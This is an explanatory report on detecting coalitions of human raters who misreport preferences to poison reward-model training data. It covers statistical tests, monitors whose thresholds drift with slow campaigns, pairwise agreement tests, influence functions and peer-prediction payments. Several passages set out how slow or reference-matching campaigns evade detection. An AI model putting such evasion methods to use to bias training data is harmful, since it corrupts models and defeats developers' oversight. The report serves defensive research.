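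The attack changed a fifth of the ratings in each batch but moved the batch further from its reference only 63.8% of the time. The invented accounts were easier to identify when each gave more false ratings. The ROC-AUC of the evidence score was 0.500 when each account gave one false rating, and 0.797 when the researchers spread the same false ratings over fewer accounts, so that each gave 16.

That increase is less impressive than it looks, because an investigator could have counted each account's reviews in the sampled batches instead of using the evidence score. Real reviewers hardly ever appeared more than once, so the count alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.998 or more as soon as each invented account had two reviews.

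A fairer comparison matched each invented account with an honest one that occupied the same eight places in the unaltered reviews. Counting reviews couldn't distinguish the two, while the evidence score had a ROC-AUC of 0.744. When the researchers removed each account's own review from the batches used to score it, the ROC-AUC rose slightly to 0.779. Most of the signal therefore came from the other false ratings in the same batches.

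In another version, Guo and colleagues changed ratings in pairs that kept the batch average the same, for example by turning two threes into a one and a five. A test based on the average had a ROC-AUC of 0.500, compared with 0.909 for the Wasserstein distance and 0.967 for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which depends on the share of each rating but not on how many stars apart the ratings are.

This version also shows how much repetition helps. The false ratings increased the Wasserstein distance in only 55.7% of the batches, but after eight batches, the colluding account scored higher than its honest twin in 90.9% of pairs.

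A real auditor has no unaltered copy of a batch to compare it with. In a test closer to actual use, Guo and colleagues hid 1,500 invented accounts among about 1.68 million real ones and ranked the accounts by the evidence in the reviews as they stood. An investigator working down that list would have had to inspect about 5,100 accounts to find half of the invented ones, but only about 900 if the accounts had been ranked by number of reviews.

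Paid raters often give many reports each, so activity alone may not expose a coalition among them. The comparison with real accounts that had exactly eight reviews is therefore more relevant. The typical invented account ranked above 92.6% of these real accounts, and a threshold that flagged 1% of them would have caught 16.3% of the invented ones. The 92.6% and 16.3% figures are rough, because each run had only about 95 such real accounts and some of those may have been fraudulent.

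Guo and colleagues repeated the experiments with electronics reviews and got similar results, including a ROC-AUC of 0.794 in the comparison with honest twins. For the home and kitchen products, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.618 with a reference history of 60 reviews to 0.688 with 90 and 0.744 with 120. Even 120 is few compared with the more than 1,000 reports that the single-count test needs to detect a five-point shift.

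### Attacks that make totals look normal

False reports can also bring unusual totals closer to the reference. Suppose a developer expects 70% of raters to prefer A, but only 60% of the raters in one batch actually do. If a coalition misreports enough to raise the share to 70%, the batch matches the reference, and its total looks less suspicious to an auditor than the honest total would have.

This happened in the Amazon experiments when Guo and colleagues varied the number of false ratings. They used products whose later batches contained at least nine ratings below five stars, so that they could change three, six or nine ratings in the same batches.

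| Ratings changed to five stars, out of 30 | Average change in evidence | Batches with increased evidence | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.063 | 38.5% | 0.182 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 53.4% | 0.514 |
| 9 | 0.160 | 67.7% | 0.838 |

With three changes, the colluding accounts looked more honest than their twins. Many of these batches had more low ratings than their history suggested, so a few extra five-star ratings brought them closer to normal. Nine changes pushed them past normal. The results for six changes differ from those in the main experiment because of the choice of products. Including products with fewer low ratings raised the average change in evidence from almost zero to 0.076.

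A coalition that knows the reference could use this deliberately, adding false reports only when honest totals fall short of it. Guo and colleagues didn't test campaigns that time their false reports in response to the detector. Such a coalition can move unusual totals back to normal without raising suspicion, but a lasting shift away from the reference will eventually become detectable.

### When honest opinion drifts

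The Amazon data also showed how quickly a reference can go out of date. Guo and colleagues set aside reviews 241 to 300 for each product and left them unaltered. The average evidence in these batches would have been close to zero if the reference were still accurate, but it was 0.104, even after they allowed for the limited number of reviews behind each reference. Their main attack had added only 0.076 on average, so ordinary change, perhaps along with some real fraud, produced more apparent evidence than the planted manipulation. The apparent evidence was also larger in the last 30 of these reviews than in the first 30.

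The obvious remedy is to keep updating the reference, but a slow campaign's false reports then become part of it. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 reports a week on whether raters prefer a shorter answer, and compares each week's share with the average of the previous ten weeks. Honest opinion stays evenly split. A coalition submits two more false reports each week than the week before, which raises the share by 0.2 points a week. The ten-week average lags the current week by 5.5 weeks, so the expected gap between the current share and that average stays at 1.1 points however long the campaign lasts.

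With a 1% false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold is about 3.9 points, and the campaign raises the chance of an alarm in any week only to about 5%. After 100 weeks, the coalition has moved the share by 20 points, while the developer has seen about five alarms instead of the one expected by chance. Comparing the share with the first week's would have made the change obvious.

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a related kind of monitor, which adjusts its own alarm threshold after every observation. The work concerns fault detection in general and uses simulated data, but the mechanism is the same. Let $s_t$ be the latest measurement and $q_t$ the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm if $s_t$ is above $q_t$, and then sets

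$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta(e_t - \alpha)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the intended alarm rate and $\eta$ controls the speed of adjustment. Each alarm raises the threshold and each quiet step lowers it slightly. As long as the threshold stays within a bounded range, the long-run alarm rate must equal $\alpha$, whether or not anything is wrong. An alarm rate that stays on target therefore doesn't prove that the data are honest.

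A sudden, lasting shift of size $\delta$ produces about $\delta/\eta$ extra alarms in total. In Atarmla's simulations, $\alpha$ was 10% and $\eta$ was 0.05, so a shift of two standard deviations caused exactly 40 extra alarms. The alarm rate then returned to 10%, although the shift remained. When the measurements rise steadily by $c$ per step, the alarm rate settles at $\alpha + c/\eta$ until the rise stops, unless the rise is too fast for the threshold to follow. A rise of 0.0005 standard deviations per step kept the rate at 11%, however far the measurements had already moved.

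The speed of a campaign can affect detection more than its eventual size. In one comparison, a sudden shift of four standard deviations briefly raised the alarm rate to 26%, while a gradual shift of eight never raised it above 14%.

An auditor can recover some statistical power by monitoring the alarm rate. Each alarm raises the threshold and makes another alarm less likely, so over long periods the rate varies much less than it would if alarms were independent. Atarmla compared a detector that accounted for this with one that treated alarms as independent, after adjusting both so that neither raised a false flag in 40 honest runs. When the alarm rate rose by 1.6 percentage points, the first detector caught all 40 cases and the second caught 12%.

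Better calibration can only help so much, however, if the auditor tolerates some honest change. Suppose the auditor allows honest support for A to move by up to half a percentage point a month in either direction, and wants a low false-alarm rate for every such movement. Honest support then falls by half a point a month while a coalition adds a full point. The reported share rises by half a point a month, which honest change alone could also have produced. After 20 months, the coalition has added 20 points, but the reported share has risen by only 10.

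Atarmla proves that this applies to every test. If the auditor must tolerate honest drift up to a certain speed, a campaign of up to twice that speed can go undetected. Twice the speed is the worst case, which requires honest opinion to move in the opposite direction as fast as the auditor allows. If honest opinion stays still, only a campaign within the tolerated speed is sure to look honest.

If new reports are compared with a fixed reference, honest change will eventually look like manipulation. Updating the reference from incoming reports can make manipulated reports part of the baseline. A developer could avoid both problems by regularly drawing a fresh trusted sample and comparing its answers with the ordinary reports from the same week, since honest change would affect both groups. A slow campaign would also become easier to detect as its effect accumulated, and about 160 reports from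 each group are enough once the coalition has moved the share by 20 points.

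## What does knowing who gave each report add?

Knowing who gave each report lets an auditor look for raters who agree more often than the outputs can explain. Honest raters agree because some outputs are better than others, so a high rate of agreement isn't suspicious in itself. But the auditor can estimate how often two honest raters should agree, and a pair that agrees much more often than that is probably linked in some way. The link may be a secret agreement or something innocent, such as a shared background or use of the same chatbot.

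### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard way to estimate how much agreement to expect comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true answer. In their model, each item has a hidden true answer $y$, and each rater has a fixed chance of giving each report for each true answer. The chance that $M$ raters give the reports $x_1, \dots, x_M$ is then

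$$P(x_1,\dots,x_M \mid y) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} P_m(x_m \mid y)$$

Multiplying the chances assumes the raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this the model's key assumption. Preference questions may have no true answer. In that case, $y$ stands for whatever the raters' picks have in common, which is roughly the output most careful raters would choose.

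To fit the model, a computer first guesses the true answers, for example by taking the majority's picks, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

A small example shows why this can work without known answers. Suppose raters choose between two outputs, and rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whichever output is better. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

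$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j), \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Three raters give three such equations. If each pair agrees on 58% of items, the left side of each equation is 0.16. Assuming the raters do better than chance, each $2p_i - 1$ is then 0.4, so each rater is right 70% of the time.

Now suppose two of the three copy from each other but are still right 70% of the time. They agree with each other on every item and with the third rater on 58%. Solving the same equations gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copiers and 58% for the honest rater. A developer who weighted raters by these estimates would ignore the honest one. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) has a similar example with three language models, two of which share much of their training data. In that example, assuming independence gives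 the opposite label from the correct calculation.

Three raters are too few to expose the copying, because three accuracies can explain almost any three agreement rates. Four raters have six agreement rates, which four accuracies usually can't explain if two of the raters are linked. Even then, it may be unclear who is linked. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 75% of items and every other pair agrees on 58%. Raters 1 and 2 may be linked, or they may be honest and about 85% accurate, while raters 3 and 4 are linked and about 61% accurate. More raters help show who is linked, as long as most of them are honest.

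### Testing a pair of raters

In a larger pool, the auditor can estimate two suspects' accuracy from how often they agree with everyone else, then check how often they agree with each other. If each is right 70% of the time, they should agree on 58% of items. Over $n$ shared items, that rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42 / n}$. Suppose the two agree on about 75%.

| Shared items | Standard deviation of the agreement rate | Distance of 75% from 58% |
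|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.6 points | 1.1 standard deviations |
| 50 | 7.0 points | 2.4 standard deviations |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 4.9 standard deviations |

Over ten items, the extra agreement is almost no evidence of collusion. The auditor needs about 120 shared items to catch 80% of pairs whose true agreement rate is 75% while flagging only one honest pair in 1,000.

*Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) states that collusion is impossible to detect without known true answers. The pairwise test does without them by assuming that honest raters make independent errors, so an auditor can trust the result only as much as they trust that assumption.

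The assumption fails if some items are harder than others. In the Dawid–Skene model, a report depends on the item only through its true answer, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. Suppose that raters are right 90% of the time on half the items and can only guess on the rest. They are right 70% of the time overall, but two honest raters agree on 66% of items. Over 200 items, that is 2.3 standard deviations above the 58% expected if all items were equally hard. Some later models, such as GLAD, give each item its own difficulty, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). The auditor can also compare how often the suspects agree with how often other pairs of raters agree on the same items, which accounts for anything that affects everyone equally.

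### How often do two raters judge the same outputs?

Feedback datasets rarely contain close to 120 shared items per pair of raters. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses a preference dataset with 10,461 comparisons, four raters for each comparison and about 180 comparisons per rater, which implies roughly 230 raters. If the developer assigned them at random, two raters would share 2.3 comparisons on average. In a second dataset, where five raters judged each of 3,459 social media comments, the average would be 1.2. If two honest raters are each right 70% of the time and share three items, they agree on all three about 20% of the time, so even perfect agreement on so few items is no evidence of a link.

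A coalition can change a reward model without its members judging the same outputs. If each member picks the longer answer on a different set of prompts, the reward model learns to favour length, even though the auditor has no shared prompts on which to compare the members' choices. The auditor could instead compare how strongly each rater favours length, but honest raters may also prefer longer answers.

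### False accusations

Searching a large pool of raters also produces many false alarms. A pool of 1,000 raters contains 499,500 pairs. If every pair shared enough items to be tested, a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 500 pairs that have no link. The share of flags that are mistaken depends on how the colluders organise themselves. Suppose there are 50 colluders and the test catches 80% of linked pairs.

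| How the 50 colluders are organised | Linked pairs | Linked pairs flagged | Share of flagged pairs with no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 50 | 1,225 | 980 | 34% |
| Ten groups of five | 100 | 80 | 86% |
| 25 groups of two | 25 | 20 | 96% |

In the best case for the auditor, about a third of flagged pairs are innocent. Accusing everyone in a flagged pair would be much worse, because each honest rater belongs to 999 pairs. If false flags are independent, an honest rater has a 63% chance of being falsely flagged at least once, so the developer would accuse about 600 of the 950 honest raters.

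Counting flags per rater helps detect a large group. A typical member of the group of 50 appears in about 40 flagged pairs, compared with about one for an honest rater. The auditor can also test the flagged pairs again on fresh items. In the first row of the table, a second test would keep about 784 of the 980 linked pairs and, on average, 0.5 innocent pairs.

The auditor could instead raise the threshold until the whole search has only a 5% chance of flagging any honest pair. To be flagged, a pair then has to exceed its expected agreement by about 5.2 standard deviations, so even 75% agreement over 200 items falls just short. To keep 80% power, the auditor would need about 300 shared items per pair instead of 120.

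All these remedies guard against chance agreement. Two honest raters who agree for some lasting reason will agree again on the fresh items, and a stricter threshold may still flag them.

### Raters who admitted copying

Researchers can seldom check such accusations, because colluders rarely confess. In *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014) studied a case where some did. A large online retailer gave them ratings from 1 to 10 that 123 people had submitted on 20 tasks. Afterwards, 36 of them admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to 11 members. The researchers describe this kind of collusion as a way to get paid without working, in which one member does the work and the others copy the ratings with small changes to hide it. The colluders don't care which product does well, so this is not collusive misreporting, but it leaves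 similar traces.

The detection method first subtracts each task's average rating, so two raters don't appear similar just because they both liked a popular product. It then compares the two raters' remaining patterns of high and low ratings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the patterns match in shape and around 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers flagged every pair with a similarity above 0.85.

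They caught 94.74% of the known colluders, and 85.71% of the raters they flagged were known colluders. Those percentages fit 36 correct flags, six mistaken flags and two misses. That would make 38 known colluders, two more than the paper reports. Some of the six raters counted as mistaken flags may have colluded without admitting it.

The results were this good partly because colluders made up about 30% of the pool, a share that KhudaBukhsh and colleagues acknowledge is higher than usual. If only 30 raters in 1,000 colluded and the error rates stayed the same, the method would flag about 28 colluders and 68 honest raters. It could well flag more honest raters than that, since each would have more people to match by accident.

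In simulations, accuracy reached 99% once each rater had done about 25 tasks, far fewer than the 120 that the test on binary choices requires. A rating from 1 to 10 carries more information than a choice between two outputs, and the simulated colluders copied every answer.

Copying also distorted the results, apparently without anyone intending it. On half of the real tasks, it moved the average rating by at least 5.33%, and on one by 17.94%. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues corrected for this by counting each detected group as a single rater, which cut the median error to 0.70% and the largest to 2.85%. A developer whose evidence is uncertain may prefer this correction to banning people, because two honest raters who happen to think alike would lose some influence but keep their jobs.

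### Raters who ask a language model

Lazy raters can now copy from a chatbot instead of a colleague. To find them, Zhang and colleagues adapted peer prediction, a way of paying raters according to how well their answers match other people's. The developer asks a language model the same questions and groups them by the model's answer.

Among comparisons on which the language model prefers A, two raters who copied the model will both say A, whether the developer compares their answers to the same question or to two different questions. Honest raters agree more often on the same question, because they are responding to the same outputs. A rater's score is the rate of agreement with another rater on the same question minus the rate on different questions, so raters who copied the model score about zero. For example, suppose A really is better in 80% of these comparisons and honest raters are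 right 90% of the time. Two honest raters then agree 82% of the time on the same question and about 62% of the time on different questions, for a score of 0.20.

Each rater's score averages over everyone who judged the same questions, so no two raters need to have many questions in common. But the score is evidence about that rater alone and doesn't show who is working with whom.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by replacing some real raters with simulated cheats. Up to 20% of the raters copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common answer. On the preference data, the method had an average ROC-AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four other methods, including 0.68 for Dawid–Skene. Each of the other methods scored 0.45 or less in a tenth of the trials, which means that in those trials it tended to rank honest raters as more suspicious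 than cheats. On three other labelling tasks, the method beat the best alternative by only 0.01 or 0.02.

The method works best if the developer queries the same model that the raters used, because much of the agreement from copying can remain if the models differ. Zhang and colleagues also prove that any remaining correlation can, in some cases, let raters who mix copied answers with their own judgement score higher than honest raters. The study used GPT-4 and other models that are now old. A newer model might be harder to tell from an honest rater if its picks resemble people's more closely. A coalition that follows a private script is even harder to detect, because the developer cannot obtain the script's answers.

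### Collusion among reviewers

Conference reviewers who are also authors have a stronger reason to collude, since they can accept each other's papers. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *CABAL* that the organisers of AAAI-27, an AI conference, reported evidence in July 2026 that reviewers had coordinated their bids for papers so they could review one another's work. In response, the organisers restricted assignments in which two reviewers judge each other's papers and audited the remaining cases.

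Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, test a suspected group by deleting its reviews and recalculating the results. They measure how many of the group's own papers lose their place and how much the scores of other papers rise. They also check for unusually strong disagreement about the group's papers, since honest reviewers will contradict the inflated scores. They repeat each calculation for 200 random groups of the same size and flag the suspected group only if its result is among the most extreme 1%.

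The tests were run on data from two sources with planted collusion, which made colluders 2.5 times as likely to review each other's papers as they would be by chance. One source was ICLR 2021, a conference with 2,594 submissions, and the other was DPR, an experiment with 136 reviewers. The table shows roughly how large a colluding group had to be before each test reliably caught most of the strategies it could detect at all.

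| Test | ICLR 2021 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the group's own papers | 50 | 40 |
| Effect on other papers | 20 | 10 |
| Disagreement about the group's papers | 80, obvious strategies only | Never |
| All three combined | 20 | 25 |

These figures are for an auditor who already suspects the right people. To search without suspects, Rabinovitz and colleagues divided 6,385 reviewers into 79 clusters by research interests and institution. For each of the three tests, they took the ten most suspicious clusters, then added or removed one reviewer at a time to make each cluster look as suspicious as possible. They allowed for the size of the search by comparing the result with the most extreme of 79 random groups. A broad list of suspects contained about 80% of the planted group, but nearly half the people on it were innocent. A stricter list contained only about 20% of the planted group,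 but for larger groups, more than 90% of the people on it were colluders. The broad list was statistically significant in every run once the planted group had about 30 members, and the stricter list was once the group had about 120.

Random groups may be a poor comparison for honest specialists, who share tastes as well as a field. The researchers found no significant group when they ran the search on data without planted collusion. But because the real reviewers were anonymous, the researchers had matched reviews to author profiles at random, which removed from the data any tendency for people in one field to score alike.

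In *CABAL*, Zhou and colleagues simulated a conference in which language models played 140 reviewers, 18 of whom colluded by bidding for each other's papers within their own areas of expertise. One detector had to flag 89 reviewers to find 16 of the 18, because honest reviewers also bid for papers close to their own work. A detector that used only the strongest bids flagged about four reviewers, about three of them colluders. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) found that undetected colluders in one dataset could get themselves assigned to review up to 30% of the papers written by other members of their group.

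Raters of AI outputs don't submit papers, so an auditor would have to guess what a suspected group wants. If the group seems to favour a certain product, the auditor could delete its reports, refit the reward model and see whether the product's reward falls more than it does after deleting the reports of random groups. The fairest comparison would be with groups of honest raters with similar backgrounds.

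### Tracing a reward model's errors to particular reports

An auditor can also start from a fault in the reward model and work back to the reports that caused it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, do this with a small set of trusted comparisons. For each training label, they estimate how the model's error on the trusted set would change if that label counted slightly more:

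$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the direction in which label $i$ affects the fit, $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the direction in which the trusted error rises fastest, and $H$ describes how sharply the fit to the rest of the data worsens as the model's parameters move away from their fitted values. A large positive value means that the label increases the trusted error. The estimate avoids retraining the model once for every label.

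Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a separate test, they reversed 4.17% to favour answers that flattered the user. Their method detected the reversed labels with a ROC-AUC of 0.80 in the length test and 0.711 in the flattery test, while other methods that score each label reached about 0.6. They also ran the length version on the original labels. Human checkers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, 38 to be correct and 15 to be ties. They judged 13 of 100 random labels to be wrong.

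Fifty trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When the trusted set came from another dataset, the ROC-AUC for detecting length bias fell to 0.620. The developer also has to know which fault to look for, since the trusted set for length bias consisted of comparisons in which the better answer was short.

The method finds harmful labels without using raters' identities, even if no two raters judged the same outputs. Knowing the identities would let the auditor add up the scores of each rater's labels. Suppose scores for honest and false labels follow bell curves of equal width, and a single false label can be distinguished from an honest one with a ROC-AUC of 0.80. If each rater gave four labels, total scores would distinguish a rater whose labels were all false from one whose labels were all honest with a ROC-AUC of about 0.95. If the four false labels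 were among 180 from the same rater, the ROC-AUC would be about 0.60.

### Innocent reasons for agreement

Shared culture can make honest raters look as if they are colluding. Suppose two raters come from a country whose customs differ from the majority's on a quarter of the questions. Each gives the majority's answer 10% of the time on those questions and 90% of the time on the rest. The Dawid–Skene model would estimate their accuracy at 70% and predict that they agree on 58% of items. But they actually agree on 82%, more than the suspicious pair in the earlier test, even though each answered alone and truthfully.

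Developers also create agreement on purpose. Coyne notes that OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for the raters of InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When selecting raters, they also tended to reject people who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. An answer in such a chat room can change many raters' reports on the same day, much as a message from a coalition's leader would.

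Working conditions may have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or long exposure to distressing material could change which answers raters prefer, and that people working under the same conditions might shift together. Selecting raters for agreement wouldn't remove a bias they all share. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but don't claim to have observed the effect. They also note that public preference datasets don't reliably include rater identities and often lack records of who was assigned which task, so outsiders may be unable to run any of these checks.

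Raters who use the same AI assistant will share its mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly language models err together when they act as judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For $k$ equally correlated judges, the number of independent judges who would provide as much information is

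$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. These were different models with no agreement between them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points to the training data and methods that such models have in common. Raters who all consulted a single model would probably match even more closely.

Careless raters can also err in the same direction, as Ghafouri and colleagues found in two feedback datasets. In each of these cases, the agreement is real and may last for years. More data would make the auditor more certain that two raters are linked but wouldn't show why.

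### Assigning work so that the causes come apart

A developer can learn more about the cause by randomly assigning raters to items and conditions. If raters choose their own tasks, two people with the same interests will see the same items, and colluders can arrange to meet on the items they care about. Random assignment prevents both. But in a large pool, it leaves any two raters with almost no items in common, so the developer also has to plan for some shared items.

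One way is to put 1,000 raters into random panels of 20 and give each panel 120 items in common. The developer could then test 9,500 pairs, and a test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about ten of them. Those are only 2% of all pairs, so the developer would have to reshuffle the panels regularly. Giving all 1,000 raters the same 120 items would cover every pair, but colluders who compared notes would soon recognise those items and could answer them honestly.

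Other changes help to separate particular causes.

| Possible cause | What the developer can do | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or chat room | Assign raters at random to separate rooms | Extra agreement appears mainly within rooms |
| Working conditions | Vary shifts and workloads at random | Agreement follows the shift or workload |
| Same AI assistant | Hold some sessions where raters have no access to it | Agreement falls in those sessions |
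| Shared culture | Compare the pair with others of the same background | The pair no longer stands out |
| Copying during the work | Have the pair judge new items without contact | Agreement falls to the normal level |

A simple precaution against copying is to randomize the order of the two outputs separately for each rater. Passing on "left, left, right" is then useless, and colluders have to describe the outputs instead.

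None of these changes exposes a coalition whose members have memorised a rule. If they have agreed to prefer any answer that recommends a certain brand, they can follow the rule alone, on new items, in a supervised room. Two honest raters who love the brand would give the same reports. The developer could look for signs that the raters were recruited, such as accounts opened on the same day or payments from the company, but those signs are not in the reports.

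## Can payments or robust training make detection unnecessary?

Neither payments nor robust training makes detection unnecessary. Payments can make careful, honest work more profitable than lazy copying, but they have little influence on raters who care more about the trained model than about their pay. Training methods that allow for false labels limit the damage a small coalition can do, but some error remains no matter how much data the developer collects. These methods can also discount the reports of an honest minority, which may look just like a coalition's.

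### Paying raters for agreement

Peer prediction pays a rater according to how their report relates to other raters' reports, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answers. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. The simplest agreement payment rewards two raters whenever they give the same answer to the same question.

Suppose raters judge whether each output is acceptable. Half of the outputs are acceptable, and a careful rater judges 70% of all outputs correctly. Two careful raters then agree on 58% of outputs. If they both say yes to everything, they agree on every output without reading any.

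Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove this gain by using several questions at once. Their mechanism pays 1 if two raters agree about the same output and subtracts 1 if the first rater's report on a second output matches the other's report on a third. Zhang and colleagues used the same comparison to find raters who copied a language model. The table shows the average pay per output.

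| What both raters do | Agreement on the same output | Agreement on different outputs | Simple agreement pay | Multi-task pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully and report honestly | 58% | 50% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Always say yes | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss separate coins | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Say yes to the longer half of the outputs | 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Saying yes to everything now earns nothing. If careful raters are right with probability $p$ and a share $h$ of the outputs is acceptable, honest work earns

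$$2(2p-1)^2\,h(1-h)$$

on average (the published formula leaves out the factor of two). The reward is thin when one answer is nearly always right. With 90% of outputs acceptable, it falls from 0.08 to about 0.03.

The developer can multiply all payments by a constant to cover the cost of effort. If judging an output carefully takes four cents' worth of a rater's time, each unit in the first example has to be worth more than 50 cents. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest rating is then an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by abandoning it alone. They also prove that no other equilibrium in their model pays raters more.

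*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) shows that when questions have more than two answers, raters can gain by merging neighbouring grades. Suppose raters grade outputs poor, fair or good, and often disagree about whether an output is poor or only fair. If honest raters give matching grades on 64% of outputs and on 38% of pairs of different outputs, they earn the difference, 0.26. If they agree to report "poor" for both lower grades, those figures could rise to 80% and 50%, which would earn them 0.30 for less informative reports.

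Such overlap between grades is common. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other's work. The condition that rules out gains from merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more.

Their alternative, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, also gives credit for a pair of different grades if one makes the other more likely than usual. A "poor" and a "fair" now count as a match, so honest raters in the example earn 0.30, the same as those who merge the grades. The mechanism guarantees that no joint strategy in the model pays more than honesty, and that any strategy that ignores the outputs pays less.

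### What coalitions can still do

These guarantees fail in the case shown in the last row of the payoff table. Two raters who follow the length rule always agree about the same output but match only half the time on different outputs, exactly as if they had perfect judgement. They earn more than six times as much as honest raters without assessing quality.

The proofs don't cover this rule because the model assumes that each rater can tell outputs apart only by their own private judgement of them. Shnayder and colleagues give each rater the questions in a random order, which defeats a plan such as "yes to the first, no to the second" but doesn't hide an output's length. They acknowledge that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown had already pointed out, in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), that raters who coordinate on some unintended signal may earn more than honest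 ones. The assumption is still standard. For example, *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) has each rater apply one fixed strategy to their private signals on every task.

Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out collusion by assuming that raters don't know who their partners are. But colluders who have already agreed on the length rule only need a fair chance of being paired with each other. Suppose the developer pairs raters at random, a share $c$ of the pool follows the rule, and length has nothing to do with quality. A colluder earns 0.50 when paired with another colluder and nothing with an honest rater, or $0.50c$ on average. Reporting honestly would earn the same rater $0.08(1-c)$. The rule pays better once $c$ exceeds about 14%, or a lower share if we count the effort it saves.

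Anyone who claims that payments resist collusion must therefore specify which coalitions the claim covers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of infrastructure for trade between AI agents, proposes calling a mechanism $(\tau, B)$-collusion-resistant if no coalition of up to $\tau$ members can raise its combined expected payoff by more than $B$, given a stated set of strategies and account of what the members value. If those strategies include the length rule, a pair of colluders whom the developer happens to match gains 0.84 per shared output, compared with the 0.16 the pair would have earned honestly.

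The guarantees for larger pools also cover only one rater lying at a time. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, proves that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are many participants and their prior beliefs vary. A participant then has little to gain from tailoring lies to particular peers if everyone else is honest.

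It is unclear how often real people exploit such openings. Shnayder and colleagues cite one experiment in which participants settled on uninformative answers and another in which this didn't seem to be a problem.

### When everyone shifts together

Raters who give scores instead of yes-or-no answers can collude by adding the same amount to every score. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for estimates of soil carbon, which determine how much landowners are paid. Each participant reports an estimate and its uncertainty. The payment mechanism treats the report as a forecast of the other participants' estimates and pays more for closer forecasts.

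The payment depends on the differences between estimates, so if all participants shift their estimates by the same amount, nobody's pay changes. If only some do, they lose money on comparisons with the rest. Suppose eight equally precise raters score an output and some of them add one point.

| Raters who add a point | Honest peers among each one's seven comparisons | Rise in the average score |
|---|---|---|
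| 1 | 7 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

As the coalition grows, each member's expected penalty shrinks and the group shifts the average more. With seven colluders, the one honest rater disagrees with all seven peers and loses far more than any colluder.

Song and colleagues calculated the penalty for reports from eight machine-learning models. The penalty fell gradually as the coalition grew and vanished only when all eight joined. Human raters may find it harder to apply a constant shift, but a coalition could do much the same thing by agreeing to give every answer from one company an extra point.

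### Can payments bind raters who care about the model?

Peer prediction assumes that raters care about what they report only because it affects their payment. Shnayder and colleagues state that their theory excludes someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers. The same exclusion applies to a rater who wants a chatbot to recommend a certain product.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) covers raters who don't value every extra unit of pay equally, for instance because they get a bonus only above some threshold. But it still assumes that the rater cares only about the score and that the peer is honest, so it doesn't address collusion.

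Larger payments make it more expensive to bribe raters to lie, but the developer has to offer them on every question. In the yes-or-no example, reversing an honest answer lowers the chance of agreement from 58% to 42%. If each unit is worth 50 cents, the rater loses an average of eight cents, so an outside group could buy 1,000 false reports for a little over $80. Multiplying the payments by ten would raise the group's cost to about $800, but it would also add about $36,000 to the developer's bill for 100,000 honest reports, unless the developer cut basic pay.

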